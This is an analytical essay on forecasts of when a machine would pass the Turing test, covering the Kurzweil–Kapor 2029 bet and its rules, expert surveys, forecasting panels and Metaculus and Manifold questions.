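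French's claim about human experience could still be true if reading counts as experience. He could say that language models have acquired the experience of millions of people second-hand. But the claim would then no longer imply that a computer without a body will fail, and that implication was why it mattered as a forecast. Turney anticipated this reply and thought it went too far to call a computer embodied because it could search the web. Landgrebe and Smith did not insist on human biology either, and allowed that something with real intentions might evolve to hold convincing conversations.

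A forecast can also come true when the argument behind it is wrong. Mitchell Kapor bet against a machine passing by 2029, arguing that it would need human experience to pass. If an expert exposes a machine in a two-hour interview by asking it to count words, that won't show he was right about experience. Similarly, GPT-4-Turbo probably failed Temtsin and colleagues' test because it wrote formally, not because it never had a childhood. Kapor's argument would have stronger support if a machine failed on questions about bodies and feelings but did well on everything else. The closest case so far is the model that knew rock climbers' slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

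French's advice to measure answers rather than trust a judge's impression has held up better than his forecast. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model could still pick out GPT-5's answers when people barely could. But the model relied on surface features of the text, so its success does not support French's view that a machine's associations would expose it.

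## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on 2029

Like French, Mitchell Kapor doubted that a machine without a human life could pass as human, but he also put money on a deadline. In 2002 he bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The bet was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for predictions about the distant future.

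Long Bets invests the money until it settles a bet, and its odds are always even. Taking even odds shows only which side of 50% a person is on, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for either man. Kurzweil might have put his chance of winning at 55% or at 99%. Because the money goes to charity, a person might take the side they think less likely to win for the sake of the argument. However, both men also wrote essays explaining why they expected to win.

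### Kapor's case

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts. He thought conversation was much harder because a judge can ask about anything in human experience and how one part of it relates to another.

Kapor argued that people are conscious, have bodies, and learn by perceiving and acting on the world, and that their feelings shape what they can think. In his view, a computer has none of this and so can't have human experiences, and a "smart judge bent on exposing it" would succeed by asking about them.

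Kapor argued that a machine could not learn most of what people know about physical and emotional experience by reading. He considered this knowledge tacit, meaning that people never write it down and couldn't fully put it into words if they tried.

He also pointed to AI's record of failed predictions. Investment in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, boomed in the 1980s and then collapsed because the programs worked only in narrow fields. Kapor suspected that comparing the brain to a computer would one day look as dated as comparing it to a telephone switchboard.

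Kapor's best argument is the one about tacit knowledge, but it has a gap because the judge and the machine communicate only in writing. The machine therefore needs to describe being cold and wet as people do, not to have felt it, and people have written a great deal about it. This may not be enough for a long interview with a clever judge. Kapor's argument was about such judges, so GPT-4.5's success with students and online workers doesn't refute it.

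### Kurzweil's case and his reply

Kurzweil extrapolated from two trends, the falling price of computing and growing knowledge of the brain. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a 1999 review of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, reports his prediction that by 2020 to 2025 scanners would be able to scan an entire human brain and a $1,000 computer would match its processing power. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises the fuller argument in his 2005 book. He argued that the resolution of brain scanning and the amount of data from it were doubling every year, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He concluded that engineers would have both the hardware and the software for human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He expected the machine to get much of its knowledge by reading scanned books, the step Kapor attacked.

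In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (2002), Kurzweil answered Kapor's objections in turn:

- **Bodies.** Machines will have them, in the real world or in virtual reality.
- **Emotion.** Responding to emotion is the most complex thing people do, so it will be the main target of the effort to reverse-engineer the brain.
- **Consciousness.** The test measures performance. A machine has to model itself and other people well, whether or not it is conscious.
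- **Expert systems.** They were the wrong approach, because human intelligence is mainly pattern recognition. Future machines will organise themselves, as the brain does.
- **Tacit knowledge.** Most experience isn't book learning, but machines can learn by dealing with people and by observing human interaction over the web.

Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. His answer to it was fairly close to what happened, although he pictured machines observing "full immersion" interaction, and the models that passed short tests learned mainly from text. He was right about consciousness, since a judge who sees only text cannot check for it. His answer about bodies proved unnecessary for short tests, because neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama has a body.

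### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029

Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, an extract from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, distinguished a pass that experts dispute from one that no reasonable expert doubts. He expected disputed reports to begin in the first decade of the next century and undisputed success to come between 2020 and 2070. (In 2014 he recalled the old forecast as "the first half of the 21st century", which cuts off the last twenty years of the range.)

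In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil narrowed his forecast from a fifty-year range to 2029, near the early end of that range. He has kept that date for more than a quarter of a century, including in his 2005 book and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

| Forecast made | Event | Expected | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | First disputed reports of a pass | 2000–2009 | The best-known early claims came in the early 1990s and in 2014 |
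| 1990 | A pass that no reasonable expert doubts | 2020–2070 | Still disputed |
| 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Machines pass short tests with ordinary judges |
| 1999 | Scanners can capture a whole human brain | 2020–2025 | Not achieved in the detail he meant |
| 1999 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain | 2020–2025 | About 40 times too slow in 2025, on his own figures |
| 1999 | People copy their brains into computers | 2030s | He now says 2045 |

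In an interview printed in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Kurzweil said that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct to within a year. He didn't name an independent judge, and success over ten years is weak evidence for a thirty-year forecast.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was for a much harder test than five minutes with ordinary judges, and nobody has tried that harder test. If 2029 had been his best guess for the five-minute test, it would have been four years too late, which is very good for a forecast from 1999.

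### Whether he was right about the cause

Kurzweil told TWiT that large language models were impossible until computing became cheap enough. He is surely right, but the hardware improved more slowly than he had told Kapor it would. In 2002 he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling every year. According to his 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied that amount by 2¹⁸, or about 262,000.

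He also missed his target of matching the brain with a $1,000 computer. He put the brain at 100 trillion connections with 200 calculations a second each:

100 × 10¹² × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

(The Christian Science Monitor gives the figure as 20 billion, probably a slip for 20 million billion. At 20 billion, each connection would do one calculation every 83 minutes.) In the 2025 interview he said that the latest chip did half a trillion calculations per second for each dollar. At that rate, $1,000 bought 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a fortieth of his estimate for the brain. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling about every sixteen months, the pace given in his 2024 book, the $1,000 computer will reach that estimate around 2032.

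Machines passed short tests anyway, because doing so required much less than the capacity of a human brain. Llama has 405 billion parameters, about 1/250 of the 100 trillion connections Kurzweil attributes to the brain. Parameters and brain connections are different kinds of things, but Kurzweil makes this sort of comparison himself.

Kurzweil expected brain scanning to supply the design, and he accepts that it didn't. In a talk at the South by Southwest festival, apparently in 2024, he said that the brain organises its regions differently for different jobs, while in a language model all the connections are alike. "We actually don't need that," he said of the brain's arrangement, according to Coconote's *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*. His 2024 book credits neural networks with many layers, an idea that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described to him in 1964. Rosenblatt's networks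 were loosely modelled on the brain, so Kurzweil's expectation wasn't completely wrong. But the idea was older than the scanners he was counting on, and it became practical only once computing was cheap and there was enough data to learn from.

Learning from written material, the part of Kurzweil's plan that Kapor thought would fail, worked far better than Kapor expected. Kurzweil was right about computing and reading, but wrong about brain scanning. He also overestimated both how fast hardware would improve and how much of it a short test would need, and these errors partly cancelled out. His date was probably close partly by luck. It also seems to have depended less on his argument than he suggested, since he moved his forecast for copying brains from the 2030s to 2045 but left the Turing test at 2029.

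### The rules

In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules that he and Kapor spent months negotiating. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their delegates, are two of the members, and they choose a third with a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses.

The committee picks three judges and three human foils whom the judges don't know, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the three foils and the computer by typed chat for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. All four candidates try to seem human and may invent a life history.

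The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, including by "the use of an external computer". A judge therefore can't run the transcripts through software like Zhao and colleagues' statistical model, and a foil can't ask a chatbot for help. (Read strictly, this might rule out anyone who has ever used a computer, but presumably no committee would read it that way.)

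The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils, when each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

Suppose that the judges rank the computer and three foils named Ann, Ben and Cara as follows.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
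|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ann | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 beats Ben's and Cara's, so it meets the second condition, even though Judge 3 ranked it last. If Judge 1 had swapped the computer's and Ben's ranks, the computer's median would fall to 2 and Ben's would rise to 3. The computer would then beat only Cara, so it would fail this condition. Judges 1 and 2 might still have called it human, because both found Cara less convincing.

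### The chance of passing

Suppose that each judge, independently, calls the computer human with probability *p*. The chance that exactly two judges do so is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three do is *p*³. Adding these gives the chance of meeting the first condition:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

This is 0.50 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.82 when *p* is 0.73. GPT-4.5's win rate was 0.73, but that came from a three-party test and isn't *p*, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 would probably have met this condition in 2025. A judge who guesses at random will call the machine human 50% of the time in a three-party test, but 75% of the time in the bet, where the judge has to pick the machine from four candidates. The bet's judges also have far longer to find a mistake, which should lower *p*. Their verdicts may not be independent either, because all three judges interview the same computer and could notice the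 same flaw.

The second condition, the ranking, is harder to meet than the first. If a computer imitated humans so perfectly that judges ranked the four candidates at random, it would meet the ranking condition in 56% of trials, based on a count of the possible rankings. If each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, any computer that meets the ranking condition will also have fooled at least two judges. The perfect imitation would then meet both conditions in 56% of trials and fail the other 44%.

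The number of trials the computer gets therefore matters. The rules require at least three trials in each session but give no method for combining their results.

| How the committee combines three trials | A perfect imitation's chance |
|---|---|
| One success is enough | 92% |
| Two successes needed | 59% |
| Three successes needed | 18% |

The wording favours the first reading, because it defines a pass by one set of votes from three judges and says Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. But that reading makes it easier for a weak machine to win. The Long Now Foundation may limit the sessions to two before the final one in 2029, which still allows nine trials. If the trials were independent, a machine with only a 10% chance of passing each one would have a 61% chance of passing at least once. Kapor's side could reasonably object. He and Kurzweil can agree to change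 a rule that is unfair or inconsistent, and the committee writes the detailed procedures, so they would do well to settle which reading applies before anyone sees a result.

### What the experiments leave untested

No published experiment has involved conversations nearly as long as these interviews. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, a two-hour interview would contain about 176 messages. The Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes but involved far less conversation.

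A judge with two hours can return to a subject an hour later, ask for the same story from another angle, or give the candidate a long task. Kurzweil told TWiT that machines still had to get better at keeping a consistent personality. Outright contradictions may be less of a problem, because a modern language model can process all 176 messages each time it replies, while a human foil has to remember them. Subtler signs, such as a habit of phrasing that becomes obvious only after an hour, might matter more. Llama's lower win rate in the longer games doesn't show how much judges would gain from another hour and three-quarters.

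Kapor expected a smart and determined judge, but the rules don't require one. The committee need only use its "best judgment" in choosing judges and follow Turing's 1950 paper on anything the rules don't cover. Turing wrote of an average interrogator, so Kurzweil's member could cite the paper to argue for ordinary people, while Kapor's member could argue for experts because the bet is meant to test for human-level intelligence. The third member's choice between them might then affect the result more than another year of progress in AI.

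### Disputed claims

Kurzweil's 1990 passage includes two imaginary news reports of a machine passing the Turing test. In the first, everyone celebrates. In the second, which he thought more realistic, Marvin Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus calls the result hype and asks to be the judge. Marcus made much the same complaints about the judges and the time allowed after the three-party results.

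According to the same passage, the technology to fool naive judges in short tests was nearly ready. PC Therapist fooled some judges in such a test in Boston the following year.

People congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet when the University of Reading announced Eugene Goostman's success in 2014, but he called the announcement premature. He asked Eugene how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, and Eugene replied that it had forgotten the exact number. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it. Kurzweil objected that the judges were naive, that they had only five minutes, and that posing as a foreign 13-year-old effectively restricted the conversation. The third objection is weaker than the other two because his own rules allow a computer to claim any life history.

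The Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that Kapor replied "Not at all".

Kurzweil deserves credit for declining a win that many people were ready to grant him, and for expecting claims that machines had passed. Some of those claims had little evidence behind them. Fortune (2023) wrote in June that Eugene had passed in 2014 and that ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA had passed more recently, months before Jones and Bergen published their first results. Rapaport noted in January 2026 that some people still believed language models had not passed.

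Kurzweil's forecast of disputes was fairly safe, since people were bound to argue about a test with no fixed rules. It is harder to predict how long the disputes will last, and Kurzweil has changed his estimate. In 1990 he expected at least several decades of controversy. At South by Southwest he spoke of two or three years, and in 2025 he spoke of a five-year period that had already begun and would end with everybody agreeing by 2029. Universal agreement is a very demanding standard, and it would be easier to check whether Kapor agrees.

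### Where the bet stands

Kurzweil hasn't changed the date. At South by Southwest he said that language models had arrived perhaps a year or two ahead of schedule, but he was "still saying 2029". In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he thought the date might prove conservative. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he was standing by 2029.

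Kurzweil has become less interested in the test. In 2014 he still considered it the right measure of human-level intelligence, given the right rules. When an interviewer at South by Southwest noted that he had a very specific definition of the test and asked when a machine would meet it, he answered that the test was "actually not that significant" and turned to artificial general intelligence, which he also expects by 2029. When another interviewer brought up the bet in 2025, he replied that the Turing test wasn't well defined. The test in general isn't, but he and Kapor wrote down a well-defined version for their bet. His recent statements are better evidence of what he expects from AI than of how he rates his chances under those rules.

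Kapor's view of language models is harder to establish, because his comment on Eugene came years before them.

No official session seems to have taken place so far. Any committee member can call one early but has to pay for it or raise the money, and three trials would take 72 hours of interviews. Kurzweil has little reason to hurry, since machines will probably be better in 2029. Forecasters favoured him on two online questions, according to copies from 2025. They gave 85% on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, posted by Barnett (2020), and 60% on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*.

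### Hiding what the machine knows

Kurzweil argued in 2002 that a machine would have to be more intelligent than a person to pass the test, because it is harder to defend a made-up life than a real one. In his 2024 book, he added that the machine must also hide much of its ability, because the judge would recognise it as a machine if it solved every maths problem instantly.

A user commenting on *AGI When?*, a prediction market about a demanding Turing test, argued that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules because nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The user added that either man might concede without a test. Kapor might do so if he came to believe that machines were clever enough to pass, even if nobody had trained them to.

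The experiments make the objection about training look weak. GPT-4.5 and Llama needed only a prompt to pose as a young introvert, who could believably not know many things. Meta has released Llama for others to download and adapt, so Kurzweil's side could train it to play a character if prompting wasn't enough.

Keeping this up for two hours is harder, since the machine must work out what its character would know about every subject the judge raises. One answer that is too good could give it away. In 1991, Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare made her seem like a machine, though she was human. A machine that failed this way would win the bet for Kapor without supporting his argument. He wrote that the problem lay in what the computer "does not know and cannot know", not in what it knows.

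## Surveys of experts and forecasting panels

Kurzweil and Kapor each had a public position to defend, whereas surveys collect the views of many people, usually anonymously. Most of these surveys concern human-level AI in general, and the one that came closest to a direct question about passing as human in conversation had only 21 respondents.

### The AGI-09 survey

In March 2009, researchers who hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, met in Washington for the AGI-09 conference. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked 21 of them when AI would reach four milestones. The first was passing the Turing test, which the paper described as conversing well enough to be taken for a person. The others were solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans. Eleven respondents were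 academics, including six PhD students, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports median dates for a machine passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Machines passed a five-minute version with ordinary judges in 2025. If that version counts, the 50% date was 15 years too late, though 2025 falls within the 80% range of 2020 to 2075. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 50% dates gives a 20% chance by 2025, for a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

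But that may be the wrong event to judge the forecast by. Some respondents asked which Turing test the question meant, and the researchers told them to think of a one-hour version, because chatbots might pass the five-minute one with tricks. The forecasts of those who followed this advice are still unresolved, since no published test has involved an hour of brisk conversation. Nobody knows how many of the 21 had the longer test in mind.

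Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but disagreed on the order of the other three. One put Nobel-quality science before the Turing test because a machine that passes the test must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another said a machine would need Nobel-level intelligence to pass the test and would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third thought a machine might pass a third-grade exam first, through advances in language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

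The first two respondents made the same point as Kurzweil about hiding a machine's knowledge. Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason to spend time and money giving a computer that ability, but a prompt turned out to be enough for short chats. The third respondent was talking about exams, but came closest to describing how machines learned to pass as human.

The panel also misjudged what would speed up progress. Respondents moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year in funding ($1 billion on some questionnaires, because of a typo). Several thought so much money would slow the field down, and many expected the breakthroughs to come from a few dedicated theorists. A strong majority favoured combining many techniques over relying on one. The models that passed came from companies that spent heavily on a single technique, neural networks.

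People who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI sooner than most AI researchers do, as AI Impacts points out. At AI@50, a 2006 conference of mostly mainstream researchers, 41% of those polled thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. At AGI-09, 15 of 21 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, according to the blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). The difference between the two questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

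A later, larger poll suggests that respondents weren't thinking about conversation in particular. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups of experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the combined medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, almost exactly the AGI-09 dates for the Turing test. Experts may have believed that holding a conversation required everything else people can do, or they may have given similar dates for any question about human-level machines. Neither approach would have helped them foresee GPT-4.5, which passed as human in short chats but could not do most people's jobs.

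### Essays and telephone banking

AI Impacts, a research group founded by Katja Grace, asked about narrower tasks. It surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 and about 740 in 2022, using the same wording. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a third round, which put nearly identical questions to 2,778 researchers. None of the 32 tasks in the first two rounds was passing as human in conversation, but four were related to it. The blogger Scott Alexander scored those two rounds in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk.

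| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved, by Alexander's scoring | Difference from passing as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | No conversation, and no judge looking for a machine |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | A spoken conversation, but the machine needn't hide what it is |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | The answers must be good, not human-like |
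| Read a passage aloud so that it sounds human | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Imitates a voice, but somebody else supplies the words |

The essay is least like a Turing test, since a teacher grades its quality and a very polished essay might make a reader suspect that a machine wrote it. Telephone banking is closer, but a customer who wants to pay a bill has no reason to test whether the clerk is human. Telephone banking is also harder than a Turing test in one respect, because a bank can't tolerate the invented facts that make a persona convincing.

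The 2016 respondents did well. By Alexander's count, they predicted six tasks too early and six too late, and only one result, AI's failure to beat people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They predicted 2027 for a poker milestone that a program had reached in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, achieved five tasks that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

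The count of nine early results to no late ones makes the second survey look worse than it was. Its earliest median was 2024, so no result could have been late when Alexander scored the forecasts in 2023. The eight surprises are better evidence against the survey, because well-calibrated respondents should have had about three at most across 32 tasks. But one program produced five of the nine early results, so these were not nine separate mistakes.

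In 2016, someone estimating when machines would pass as human could have used the survey's essay question, which gave 2023, two years too early for the five-minute test. They could also have used its question about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which gave 2061, 36 years too late. The survey answers did not show which question was the better guide.

The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. When the researchers asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, which they considered nearly the same thing, the median moved from 2061 to 2138. Alexander thinks many respondents had never considered such questions and made up an opinion on the spot. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues explain that the published ranges come from averaging the respondents' own probabilities, so the ranges reflect how unsure people said they were,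 not how much their answers would change under another wording.

### Panels that included an adversarial test

Two groups of forecasters gave dates for something much closer to the Kurzweil–Kapor interviews. The first group, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. The superforecasters had strong records on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

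According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, "advanced AI" in the question meant a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

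These forecasts are for a system that meets all four conditions, not just the conversation test. Such a system must have passed the two-hour test, so the median forecast for that test can't be later than the median for all four conditions, but it could be much earlier. One team argued that language models might meet the Turing-test condition within a decade if they kept improving at their recent pace. Others pointed to some 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI.

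Forecasters could not change their answers after 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that the superforecasters lacked expertise in AI and that their forecasts of how much computing power companies would use for training have already proved wrong. The computing forecasts offer a rare check on this panel's accuracy, though on a different question.

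The second panel was Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Eight of its members gave estimates in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Samotsvety (2023) counted AGI as having arrived once somebody developed a system that could pass an adversarial test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could also consult experts. The average forecast was a 31% chance by 2030, 50% by 2041 and 63% by 2050.

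| Panel | Respondents | Event | Early date | 50% date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Turing test, length unclear | 2020 (10%) | 2040 | 2075 (90%) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 32–34 | Two-hour adversarial test and three other tasks | 2035 (5%) | 2060 | 2120 (95%) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 23–24 | Same | 2029 (5%) | 2046 | 2097 (95%) |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | 8 | Adversarial test against a well-informed human | 2026 (10%) | 2041 | 2164 (90%) |

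Samotsvety's pass rule is lenient in requiring only that at least half of the judges rate the machine as more human than at least a third of the people. If three people take part, the machine only has to avoid last place with half of the judges, and a perfect imitation would have a three in four chance of doing so with each judge. Under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, a perfect imitation would pass only 56% of single trials. The human opponent makes Samotsvety's test harder, because a judge can ask difficult questions and expect good answers, so a persona that excuses ignorance, such as Eugene Goostman's, would be of little use.

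Nobody can apply that rule strictly, however, because the forecasters were told to read the definition "in spirit". A commenter had objected that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, or that an AI might pass the test and change very little. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) replied in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* that the looser reading was meant to avoid such cases. It probably made the forecast more useful as a guide to AGI, but it also means that a machine's result in a real test wouldn't settle whether the forecasters were right.

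In their previous published forecast, Samotsvety's members had put the chance of AGI by late 2042 at 32%. They attributed the change to spending more time on the arguments and to experience with the latest systems. The superforecasters gave their 2060 date before ChatGPT's release, and most of them had engaged less with AI, so the 19-year gap between the panels has several possible causes.

The panels weren't independent of other forecasts. Tournament teams cited Kurzweil, the AI Impacts surveys and the forecasting site Metaculus, and one team suggested deferring to people who had thought about the matter for longer. Several sources may therefore agree on a date because their forecasters have read each other's work.

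These figures are a good record of how much opinion varied at the time. Even among the eight Samotsvety forecasters, who had discussed the question together, 50% dates ranged from 2034 to 2060. Their average of 2041 hides that disagreement and can't show which of them understood the subject better.

### Whether experts knew more

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for signs of skill in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions.

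That comparison rests on a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. Armstrong and Sotala identified experts using a column that recorded how each person had made the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

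| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups did differ, although some are tiny. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, because they may have gone into the field because they were already optimistic.

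People with a striking prediction are also more likely to publish it. AI Impacts found that dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people. The AGI-09 median of 2040 for the Turing test was seven years later than the median of AGI researchers' public predictions for human-level AI. A survey is therefore a better guide to experts' opinions than a collection of quotations, though those opinions may be wrong.

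### Dates that stay the same distance away

The clustering remained after the correction for every group except "others". Sceptics jokingly call this pattern Platt's Law, which holds that AI is always about thirty years away. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, judged by eye that the median forecast had moved about a year later for every year that passed. Alexander found a weaker effect in the AI Impacts surveys, where the typical task's date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022.

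The data don't support the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and in the cleaned collection age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait.

A receding date can be perfectly honest. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI depends on an unpredictable breakthrough with the same chance *r* of happening each year. The median wait is then about

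ln 2 / *r* ≈ 0.69 / *r*

If a forecaster gives a breakthrough a constant 2.3% chance of happening each year, the median wait is about 30 years, and it is still 30 years after a decade in which nothing has happened. The forecast stays the same because the forecaster can't tell whether the breakthrough is getting closer, not because they are avoiding accountability. This approach is reasonable only until there is something to measure. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey seem to have kept it too long, since they expected tasks to take years when ChatGPT was only months away.

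Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This similarity is weak evidence against the other predictions, because only those with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that, if anything, the similarity suggests the older predictions came from a different distribution.

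Their more lasting point is that long-range forecasters get little feedback. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts a Turing-test pass thirty years ahead has to wait decades to find out. Even a good record doesn't fully solve this, since most of the questions behind Samotsvety's record were about geopolitics and technology and resolved within 12 months. A reader asked whether the group was also making one-year forecasts about AI, which would have helped readers decide how much weight to give each member. Yagudin answered that he had written down some loose expectations for the next generation of language models but didn't intend to share them on the forum.

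## Community forecasting questions

Anyone can give a forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus or the prediction market Manifold and change it the next day. The two sites therefore show how opinion moved while researchers were publishing their experiments, whereas a survey records opinion on one occasion. Over the year after March 2025, several of the forecast dates moved later, even though GPT-4.5 had beaten ordinary judges that month.

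### How the two sites arrive at a number

On Metaculus, each person gives a probability, or a range of possible dates if the question asks when something will happen. Metaculus publishes the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. It also calculates a second figure, which it says favours people with good records and moves the result away from the middle to correct for common biases. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found this figure only slightly more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.122 against 0.127 for the median (lower is better). A constant 50% forecast would score 0.25.

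Like the Brier score, Metaculus' scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why a simpler rule, which would award points equal to the probability given to the correct answer, fails to do this. Somebody who believes an outcome is 80% likely would expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points for saying so, but 0.8 points for claiming to be certain. Forecasts can't be scored until a question resolves, though, and some of the Turing-test questions could stay open until 2100 or 2200.

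A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. The Metaculus question *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) is about a two-hour test in which expert interviewers put the same exam questions to a machine and three graduate students. In October 2024 the median forecast was 97.5%, but the mean was 83.2%. Half of the forecasts were at 97.5% or above, so the other half must have averaged about 68%.

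Manifold works more like a stock market, mostly with play money called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens, so a price of 0.54 corresponds to a probability of 54%. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 0.16 mana per share and buys, which pushes the price up. People who stake more therefore have more influence on the price.

Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. But a wrong price can last for years in a long-running market, because traders may have little incentive to correct it. A trader who buys at 0.54 in mid-2026, believing the probability is 70%, expects to gain about 30% by the end of 2029, or less than 8% a year. Markets that close next month may offer a better use for the mana.

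### The 2029 bet and the long adversarial test

Metaculus forecasters have given Kurzweil a better chance of winning his bet with Kapor than Manifold traders have. The Metaculus forecasters gave him about an 88% chance when a user created Manifold's *AGI When?* market, in autumn 2024 or earlier, and 85% on Barnett's question in both September and October 2025. Manifold traders gave him 58% in April 2025 and 54% in June 2026, according to *Markets by Daniel Reeves*, a page on the market-tracking site Accrue.

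Manifold also has a copy of Barnett's question with the same title, listed at 55% in Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, so the wording can't explain the gap. The difference must come mainly from who takes part and how each site combines their views. For example, if forecasts of the bet are as lopsided as those on Anthony's exam question, their mean would be well below 85%.

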